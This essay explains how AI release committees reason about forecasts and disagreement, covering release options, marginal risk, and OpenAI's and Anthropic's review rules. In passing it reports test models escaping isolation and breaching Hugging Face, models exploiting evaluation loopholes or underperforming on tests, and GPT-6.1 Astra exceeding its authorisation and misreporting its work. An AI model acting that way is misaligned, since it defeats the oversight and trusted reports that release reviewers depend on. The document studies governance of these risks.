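# How advisory committees weigh competing forecasts when reviewing AI release decisions

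## What a release committee has to forecast

A release committee advises on, or decides, whether and how an AI developer releases a new model, the system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Some committees are inside the developer and others are outside it. They meet after the developer has trained the model and done some testing, but before the public can use it. The members read the test results and have to forecast who would use the model and for what, what damage might follow, and what people would lose if they never got it.

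A forecast here is the probability, or a range of probabilities, that a specific outcome will happen by a specific date if the company takes a specific option. For example, "There is a 2% chance that attackers use the model to cause more than $1 billion of damage within a year of full release" is a forecast, while "The model is dangerous" is not, because it lacks these details. The $1 billion in the example is the threshold for severe harm, which the committee fixes in advance as, for instance, a number of deaths or a sum of damage.

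### The four options

Full release means that anyone may use the model, either on the company's servers or by downloading its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The two routes need different forecasts because the company can patch or switch off a model it hosts when trouble starts, but it can't do this to copies other people have downloaded. Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, so a committee member forecasting harm from them has to count whatever anyone might do with the copies for years afterwards.

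Staged release means giving the model to a small group first and widening access only once the model meets agreed conditions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, releasing it in four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The company feared misuse of the larger versions. Its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that staggering the sizes left time for risk analysis and that findings from a small version could guide what the company did with a bigger one. A developer can also stage a release by user group. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a few selected deployers, on servers where the developer can easily update or retire every copy, so that a fault found early does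 less damage.

A staged release can still become a full release by accident if the weights leak, and a forecast for staged release has to include that chance. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before giving out the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

Delaying a release gives testers more time to examine the model. To judge whether a delay is worthwhile, the committee has to forecast how likely further tests are to find something that would change its mind. Extra weeks of testing may reveal less than they once did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that frontier models, the most capable of their day, increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

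Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Release committees usually consider delays at a later stage. Press accounts differ on whether the company also held back finished models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes of a paused release but describes postponed training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage of the announcement that covers only training. The difference matters greatly to a forecaster because a finished model awaiting release is on the company's machines, where someone could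 steal or misuse it, while postponed training leaves no new model to steal or misuse.

Withholding means not releasing the model at all, as OpenAI chose to do with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explains that the model fell slightly short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Jain also says that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to ease off when a task became difficult, and that this persistence trades off against staying in scope.

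A withheld model can still do harm, because the company may go on testing and using it. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate inside both companies over reserving future frontier models for internal use. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

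### What rivals and attackers would do anyway

A committee member who expects harm from a release also has to estimate how much of that harm would happen without it. The difference is the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to that already posed by other available systems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that an open model adds very little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But it also warns that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm could follow later, and that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison of this kind.

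OpenAI's researchers reasoned this way about gpt-oss, the company's open-weight release of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they judged the marginal risk small but called their estimate noisy, because they could not give every comparison model the same extra training for misuse and counted only test scores, not factors such as how easily a user could adapt each model. They also warned that releases that each add little risk can together bring the frontier to a high or critical level of risk. A committee that considers only marginal risk could therefore approve every release in such a series.

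A committee considering whether to withhold a model has to forecast how soon other developers will match its abilities. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. If he is right, a withheld ability will probably appear elsewhere within about a year. The committee also has to forecast who would use the time gained by withholding it.

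Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which can build working attacks on software without human help, show what such an interval can look like. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company first had the models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, after strengthening its safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners in cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought the wait had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months. On the benefit side, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the early version to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques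 got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Nearly all of this is Anthropic's account of its own decision and of a competitor's product. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did its own assessment and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports the claim about the competitor's product. The assessment can't show what the wait achieved, because nobody could observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in February.

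### Why no member has seen the outcome

Members of a release committee have to estimate the risks of a new model without the experience of many similar cases that a heart surgeon usually has when estimating the risk of an operation. Earlier models are a poor guide to abilities that only the new one has.

Severe harm is also rare, so a record without any is only weak evidence of how likely it is. Suppose that ten comparable models each went a year without causing severe harm, and treat the ten as independent. A forecaster who had put the yearly chance at 1% per model would have given this record a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, while one who had said 5% would have given it 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The record therefore favours the 1% forecast by a factor of only about 1.5.

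Feedback is also selective, in that people learn the outcome of the option they chose but not of the one they rejected. A bank, in an example from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court that detains a defendant before trial cannot learn what that person would have done if released.

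Like a bank that sees repayment records only for the loans it grants, a release committee sees outcomes only for the models it releases, and it has far fewer cases to learn from. If a released model causes a disaster, everyone hears of the mistake, but nobody finds out when a withheld model would have been harmless, so the members who argued for withholding it can go on believing that they prevented something. The committee can't use the released models to judge the withheld ones, because it withheld the ones that looked worse. Staged release partly addresses this by producing real outcomes, though they come from users the company picked for being trustworthy.

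A committee gets some news of the option it refused through rivals, as it did with GLM-5.3, but that news is uneven. *The influence of biased exposure to forgone outcomes* observes that friends are more likely to mention a party you missed if it was fun. In its experiments, such one-sided news affected people's later choices even when they could easily infer what they had not heard. Every committee member will hear about a rival's release that ends in catastrophe, but an uneventful release makes no headlines.

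The psychological evidence is mixed. *Constructivist Coding* reports that people who learned a simple decision task from selective feedback did no worse than people who received full feedback, apparently because they used general knowledge of the task to fill in the missing feedback. A release committee has much less of that knowledge, so the result probably does not carry over to its decisions.

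### Probability, calibration and expected value

Committee members can't look up the chance of severe harm in a table of past cases, so the probability each one states is a degree of belief, meaning how confident that person is. Someone who has lost her keys may be 80% sure that they are in yesterday's coat. The keys are either there or not, and the 80% describes how sure she is, given what she knows. She can check the figure by asking whether she would be equally willing to bet on the coat or on drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 80 of them red. Two committee members can hold different figures for the same model without either having miscounted.

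A conditional forecast is the probability of an event if something else is true. The chance of missing a flight might be 5% if you take the train and 25% if you drive, and you need both figures before you choose. A committee likewise needs the chance of severe harm under each option it is considering.

Asking for the chance of severe harm "if the company releases the model" can mislead. A committee member may reason that the company would release it only after reassuring late tests, and so give a low figure. Her prediction is sound, but it is a poor guide to whether to release the model now, because it relies on test results that nobody has yet. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this problem in *Decision Selection Bias*, in connection with his proposal to use betting markets to choose policies. He suggests randomly rejecting perhaps 5% of the changes that would otherwise have gone through,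 which should give good estimates of what happens without a change. Randomly making changes that had been rejected would, he thinks, have much larger drawbacks. But a release committee would need that second experiment to learn about the models it withholds, and it is hard to imagine a company releasing one in twenty alarming models just to collect data. The committee can at least ask how probable severe harm is if the company releases this model as it stands, given what the members know today.

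Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 30 of them, she is well calibrated at 30%. Her forecasts can still be uninformative, because giving the long-run average every morning would be nearly as well calibrated. She learns the next day whether it rained, but committee members may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and if a model is withheld, they never learn what would have happened had it been released.

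The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A driver who skips a $5 parking fee and runs a 10% risk of a $60 fine loses either nothing or $60 on any one afternoon. Her expected cost is $6, so paying the fee is cheaper on average.

The calculation depends on how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, and people can disagree about either. Suppose two friends are planning a picnic. If one puts the chance of rain at 20% and the other at 60%, they disagree about a fact, and a better weather report might settle it. If both say 40% but one minds getting wet more, their disagreement is about values, and no weather report will settle it. Committee members can easily mix up these two kinds of disagreement. A member who regards a certain harm as unforgivable may state a higher probability for it than she believes,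 because doing so helps her win the argument.

### Five members, one model

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, five committee members estimate the chance of severe harm within a year of a new model's full release. They have all read the same file, but their estimates are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The highest is 200 times the lowest.

They do agree on what the outcomes are worth. As their unit they take the benefit of a full release that goes well, and on that scale the expected values are:

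- full release: 1 − 40p
- staged release: 0.6 − 6p
- withholding: 0

The 1 in the first line is the benefit of full release without severe harm. The 40 is the loss if severe harm occurs, so the members regard one such event as cancelling the benefits of 40 releases that go well. Full release has a value of 1 with probability 1 − p. With probability p, severe harm occurs but the benefits still arrive, so the value is 1 − 40 = −39. The expected value is therefore (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−39) = 1 − 40p.

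Under staged release, fewer people get the model, and they get it later, so the benefit falls to 0.6. The expected loss falls much further, from 40p to 6p. Here p is still the chance of severe harm under *full* release, so the drop from 40 to 6 includes everything that staging does to reduce the danger. For example, if staging halved the chance of harm and cut its size to 30%, the expected loss would fall to 15% of its level under full release (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15).

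The 0 for withholding is a baseline, and harm can still occur under that option. Harm that rivals' models would do anyway occurs under all three options and cancels out, so p should cover only the harm that the release adds. The example assumes that the committee's recommendation does not affect how rivals behave, though in reality it might. Delay has no line because its value depends on what the extra tests might show.

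The members of this committee disagree only about p, which is a question of fact. Real members could disagree just as much about the loss of 40, which is mostly a value judgement. A member who set the loss at 400 and p at 0.5% would get the same expected loss from full release as one who set them at 40 and 5%, so nobody could tell the two members apart from their verdicts on full release alone.

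## Who reviews AI releases and what their rules say about disagreement

At a real AI company, the five members in the example would probably not make the final decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules under which internal experts study a model and give advice, and one or two executives then decide. It is easy to find out from these rules who decides, but much harder to find out what those executives should do with five estimates that range from 0.1% to 20%.

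### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers three kinds of AI ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented new route to such harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

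Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model and compare its scores with levels they chose in advance. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials run by outside specialists. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains with the safeguards in place.

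The group then considers the two reports and what other developers' models already make possible. If it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it recommends release. If it is unsure, it can ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds them inadequate, it recommends better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants any further steps to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

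The group only advises, and Appendix B of the framework gives the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The leadership may decide without the group, so the group can't hold up a release by failing to agree. OpenAI states explicitly that the group can't "filibuster", which means to block a vote by talking without end.

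Appendix B settles disagreements inside the group by having the chair make any final decisions the group needs. The leadership appoints the chair and all other members for one-year terms, which it may renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. OpenAI wants the group to offer "a diversity of perspectives", but the executive whose plans the group reviews chooses which perspectives to include.

Suppose the five hypothetical members make up the group and still agree on what the outcomes are worth. The group could then recommend any of the three options, depending on which of them is chair. The three who put the chance of severe harm at 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% would all prefer full release. For the member at 5%, full release has an expected value of −1 and staged release 0.3, so she would stage it. For the member at 20%, full release has an expected value of −7 and staged release −0.6, so he would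 withhold the model. Appendix B does not require a vote or specify how much weight the chair should give to the other four estimates.

The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors sits above the leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary", which OpenAI doesn't explain further. The board can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a reversal has to come before then. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with what people want, has since joined the committee, adding technical knowledge to the only body in this chain that can overrule the chief executive.

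The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI remove the leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group would then prevail when it and the chief executive disagree. The chair would still decide when the group's members disagree with one another, but the leadership could no longer override that decision.

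### What OpenAI has changed since spring 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the break-in at Hugging Face and to OpenAI's conclusion that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November, and it was still using the old levels that month. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which can find security flaws and build attacks on them, and rated the model Critical.

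In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the text again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI described the model's safeguards in a separate post. The Safety Advisory Group therefore had to review the company's most dangerous model to date under a framework that OpenAI itself had declared out of date.

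A second set of rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from 28 May 2026 and explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of the framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer framework refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who approves a release.

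The newer framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The damage figure in the older framework is at least a hundred times higher. Two members with different frameworks in mind could therefore give very different probabilities of "severe harm" for that reason alone, and they might argue for some time before noticing that their definitions differ.

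The 2026 framework also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. On a divided committee, a member who reluctantly accepts a release could ask for the list to include evidence that would confirm her doubts. However, OpenAI doesn't present the requirement as a way of handling disagreement, and a company could meet it with a list that everyone on the committee already accepts.

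In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a further change. Under this system, a model passes through three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. It needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. Unreleased models can also do damage, and the system partly addresses this by requiring a review before employees can start using a model for practical work.

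The Safety Advisory Group's role in these reviews is less clear. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. The 2025 framework gave the group the job of assessing every release within its scope. The group may still do so, but the newer wording would allow some reviews to go ahead without it.

OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls such cases an "aspirational north star", and the company was then still working on a framework for them. A sceptical committee member could at least challenge particular steps in a written argument, which is harder to do with a colleague's overall impression.

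OpenAI also plans to take advice from a Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners would work closely with its teams (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). The council would be advisory, so it would have no vote on releases.

### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, centres on the Risk Report. The report covers what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what safeguards are in place. It must also explain Anthropic's reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. Internal experts draft the report and the company collects feedback on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the decision. Anthropic notifies its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent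 trustees choose some of the board's members.

An expert who disagrees with the draft can use the feedback to object before the decision, but the two executives decide how much weight to give the objection.

Anthropic's earlier rules required a narrower judgment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Experts could disagree about whether a model had reached a level, but if they agreed that it had and that the safeguards were not ready, the company had to pause.

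Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this arrangement. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on what several developers do, and that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

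This reasoning gives reviewers more to disagree about, because they now have to judge the model's benefits and competitors' likely behaviour as well as the danger. Two experts with the same estimate of harm could make opposite recommendations because one expects a rival to release something similar within three months and the other within a year. The Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing and to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

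Some of the thresholds do contain numbers. A model can cross the one for automated AI research in two ways, the second of which applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

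But the route also requires it to be "plausible" that the automation of research substantially caused the doubling, and Anthropic doesn't attach a number to that word. Two experts who agree on every figure, including a 10% chance that automation was responsible, could still disagree on whether the model had crossed the threshold, because one might call 10% plausible and the other might not.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research in the policy then in force. Anthropic (2026) added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised not to rely on those assessments alone, and to write a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's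 work.

The policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic decided to write something similar without waiting to be certain that one had. This was a sensible way to act on a disputed judgement, because the extra work could begin before the experts settled their differences. The method only works when the precaution is easy enough to take whether or not the threshold has been crossed, and writing a report is much less of a burden than cancelling a release.

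Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects. The trustees can therefore request a review when they doubt the report's conclusions.

### Other companies and outside bodies

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* relies more on the written safety case. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, it can't be generally released until a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Under Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so its reviewers also have to estimate what an attacker could do without the model. Both companies name a deciding body, but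 neither framework includes a method for combining its members' probabilities.

Outside pressure has so far mostly added people who check the companies' work. In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. OpenAI introduces its new outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked them to its commitments under the accord. Some states are turning to legally required audits, as Illinois has with SB 315. In California, OpenAI supports SB 813, a bill on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

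An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure. But if the procedure is that the chair decides after hearing the evidence, the chair has followed it whether they adopt the lowest estimate or the highest. Audits would be a stronger check on how companies handle disagreement if companies first wrote down how they meant to handle it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with forecasts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its safety rules under the code, describes estimating the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and from loss of control over a model. It doesn't explain who makes these estimates or what happens when they conflict.

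For EU compliance, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks, while the Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions under Appendix B. The framework has no procedure for cases where the directors find a risk unacceptable and the committee does not.

### The nearest the rules come to weighing estimates

Both OpenAI frameworks use the phrase "holistic judgment", which is the closest they come to a rule for weighing conflicting evidence. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on test results and partly on a holistic judgment "based on the totality of available evidence", such as how sound the test methods were. This reasonably allows members to discount a flawed test, but it doesn't specify by how much, or what to do when members disagree about the amount.

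OpenAI has some rules that favor caution when test results are uncertain. It treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. If a model may be deliberately underperforming on a test, the company will either find a way around this or assume a cautiously high level of ability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

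These rules would settle some disagreements about what a model can do. If one member thinks a model can probably build a certain kind of cyberattack and another thinks it probably can't, the committee can adopt the more worrying view until better evidence arrives. But the rules mostly concern a model's abilities. Two members who fully agree about those may still put the chance of severe harm at 1% and 5%, because they disagree about how many criminals will use the model. For that kind of disagreement, OpenAI gives only a general instruction to include "appropriate safety margins".

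The standard for release has a similar gap. The Safety Advisory Group has to be confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but OpenAI puts no number on either "confident" or "sufficiently". Two members can apply the standard honestly and reach opposite conclusions if one would accept a 1% chance of severe harm and the other only 0.01%.

Anthropic discusses disagreement more directly, although between companies rather than colleagues. It notes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It suggests that the best solution is probably for third parties to determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. This would take the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it. But the third party would presumably also consist of several experts, who would need some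 way to decide when their estimates differed.

Anthropic defends its flexibility by saying that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests and safeguards will be needed. That is a good reason not to fix the tests, but a much weaker reason for leaving out how experts should state and compare their probabilities. A hospital can require every doctor on a panel to write down an estimate before the discussion, even though it doesn't know what illness the next patient will have, and an AI company could require the same of its experts.

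### Two decisions about Astra

In August 2026, Astra approached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. From the same day, according to Constantin, it also monitored all use of the model that involved tools. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI adopted this monitoring without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

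By 1 September the company had gathered more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Anyone inside the company who had argued in August for treating Astra as Critical was right by that later assessment. This is weak evidence about how often such caution is justified, because it is one case and the same company made both assessments.

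OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards despite its Critical rating. The rating covers only ability, and the decision to release depends on a further judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. A member who loses the argument over the rating could therefore still win the argument over the safeguards.

OpenAI shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Saachi Jain explained that the model fell short on staying in scope and reporting its work.

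The trade-off Jain described between persistence and staying in scope involves disagreements about both facts and values. Forecasts can address how often a persistent model would overstep its permissions in ordinary use and how much damage it would do, but how much overstepping to tolerate in return for a model that finishes the job is a value judgment. Her public explanation doesn't separate the two, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI thought serious damage was likely, or unlikely but not worth risking. In its November post, OpenAI lists the model as an example of holding back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", which makes the decision sound more like a delay than a permanent refusal.

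OpenAI has not published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation in either case. It also hasn't disclosed any member's estimate of the probability of harm, or whether the members voted. Outsiders can't tell whether the group was unanimous, whether its chair had to choose between two camps, or whether the leadership went against its advice. OpenAI probably has an internal record, because the framework requires it to document the group's decisions and reasoning and allows employees to ask for a summary of the group's recommendations.

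One mistaken forecast became public. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Someone must have judged or assumed that the model was too weak to need monitoring. Pachocki's account, as reported, doesn't cover whether a colleague disagreed at the time or what happened to any objection.

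### Disagreement among the staff

Employees outside these committees disagree about releases too. In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios on a debate over keeping future frontier models for internal use. Even people who are equally worried can disagree about this. An employee who fears public misuse may favour keeping a model inside the company, while one who fears the model itself may think this is the worst place for it, because it could interfere with the development of its successors there.

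Both companies have formal channels for employees with concerns, but these suit reports of broken rules better than disagreements about risk. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework or a problem with how the company carries it out. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to its policy on reporting violations that added ways to report and allowed informal inquiries. These channels work well for an employee who notices that a required test never took place. But an employee who thinks the company followed every rule, and still believes the chance of disaster is 5% rather than 1%, has no violation to report.

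Mills's report is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but it is not a survey and can't show how many employees hold each view or what probabilities they would put on the harms they fear.

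## Who supplies the evidence and how that shapes forecasts

Most of what a release committee knows about a new model comes from people who work for its developer. They choose the tests, run them, interpret the scores and write the report, and their employer usually wants to release the model. Even if they are honest, a committee member should read their report differently from one by someone with no stake in the release. Game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when their interests differ, helps explain how to read such a report.

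### How an honest test can favour release

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow study a person who can't lie about the result of a test but can choose which test to run. In their example, a prosecutor who always wants a conviction chooses how to investigate, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. The example also fits a developer that always wants to release its models.

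Suppose 30 out of every 100 models have adequate safeguards, and the committee releases a model if it puts the chance of adequate safeguards at 50% or more. Without a test, the committee puts every model's chance at 30%, so it releases none. With a test that always shows whether safeguards are adequate, it releases the 30 models that have them.

The developer can get more releases with an easier test. Suppose all 30 models with adequate safeguards pass, along with 30 of the 70 others. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of having adequate safeguards, and the committee releases all 60.

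The committee has reasoned correctly. It knows how easy the test is, and that a good model is 7/3 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass turns odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. Its estimates, 50% for 60 models and 0% for the other 40, also average to the 30% it started with. This average limits how many models the developer can get released. If the committee releases a share *q* of the models, each with at least a 50% chance of being good, then 0.5*q* can't exceed 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 60%.

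Half of the released models have inadequate safeguards. If the committee considers releasing and withholding equally good at that rate, it gained nothing from the test and would have done just as well to refuse all 100 models.

A stricter standard forces the developer to choose a harder test. If the committee requires a 90% chance that a model's safeguards are adequate, the developer's best test passes only 1 in 21 of the models with inadequate safeguards. The committee then releases about 33 models, including about 3 of these.

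The developer in this example tailored its test to a committee that starts at 30%. A member who starts at 10% would move only to about 21% after the same passing result, so she could still disagree with her colleagues even if everyone read the report correctly.

A test can shape a forecast without anyone intending it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to *Review of "Risks from automated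 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so sixteen such answers would hardly help a committee whose members are arguing over 1% and 5%. Anthropic followed up with the five employees who initially chose a higher answer to clarify what they had meant. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries. But it warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the results towards low risk.

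### What a developer's silence reveals

A developer can choose which results to show as well as which tests to run. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom found that withholding unfavorable information may not help the party that holds it. An employer may assume that a degree grade left off a CV was poor, and a committee can likewise assume that a missing test result was bad.

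In a simple example, every developer has tested its safeguards and found a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% chance that they are adequate, with each result equally likely. If all the developers kept quiet, the committee would assume the average, 50%, so a developer with a result of 90% or 70% would disclose it. The average for those still silent would then drop to 30%, so a developer with 50% would disclose as well. That would lower the average to 20%, and a developer with 30% would disclose too. The committee could safely assume that any developer still silent had a result of 10%.

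Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that a firm can gain by withholding a poor result when outsiders can't be sure that the result exists. Suppose that half of the developers never ran a test on which they would average 50%, while a tenth scored 30% and another tenth scored 10%. If the developers with these two low scores also stay silent, the committee's estimate for a silent developer is (0.5 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%) ÷ 0.7, or about 41%. The low scorers do better by keeping quiet, because the committee can't tell them apart from developers that never ran the test.

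A real committee is usually in Dye's position, because a company can run dozens of tests in several versions and the committee may see only the ones in the file. Suppose a developer runs the easy test from the earlier example twice, with independent results, and reports a pass if the model passes at least once. This raises a bad model's chance of a reported pass from 43% to 67%. After a reported pass, the committee should put the chance that the model is good at only 39%, which is too low for release. But if the members believe the developer ran the test once, they will put that chance at 50% and release the model.

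### Fixing the tests in advance

A developer that has to name its tests and pass marks before seeing any results can't keep testing until the model passes, or lower the mark afterwards. This rule deals with hidden failures, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test in advance, as the one in the first example did. To prevent that, the committee or someone else with no stake in the release has to choose the test.

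A fixed list of tests raises practical objections. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. It said that prespecified tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A running log could address much of this concern. Staff could still invent a test the day before the review, as long as they recorded it before running it and reported the result whatever it was.

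### Paying people to disagree

A committee could also ask one person to argue for release and another to argue against it. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why this may produce more evidence than having one impartial analyst look at both sides. If the analyst finds equally strong evidence for and against release, the two cancel out and the committee does what it would have done anyway. An employer who rewards the analyst according to the decision can't tell this apart from finding nothing. Two advocates who each gain when the decision shifts toward their side both have a reason to keep looking.

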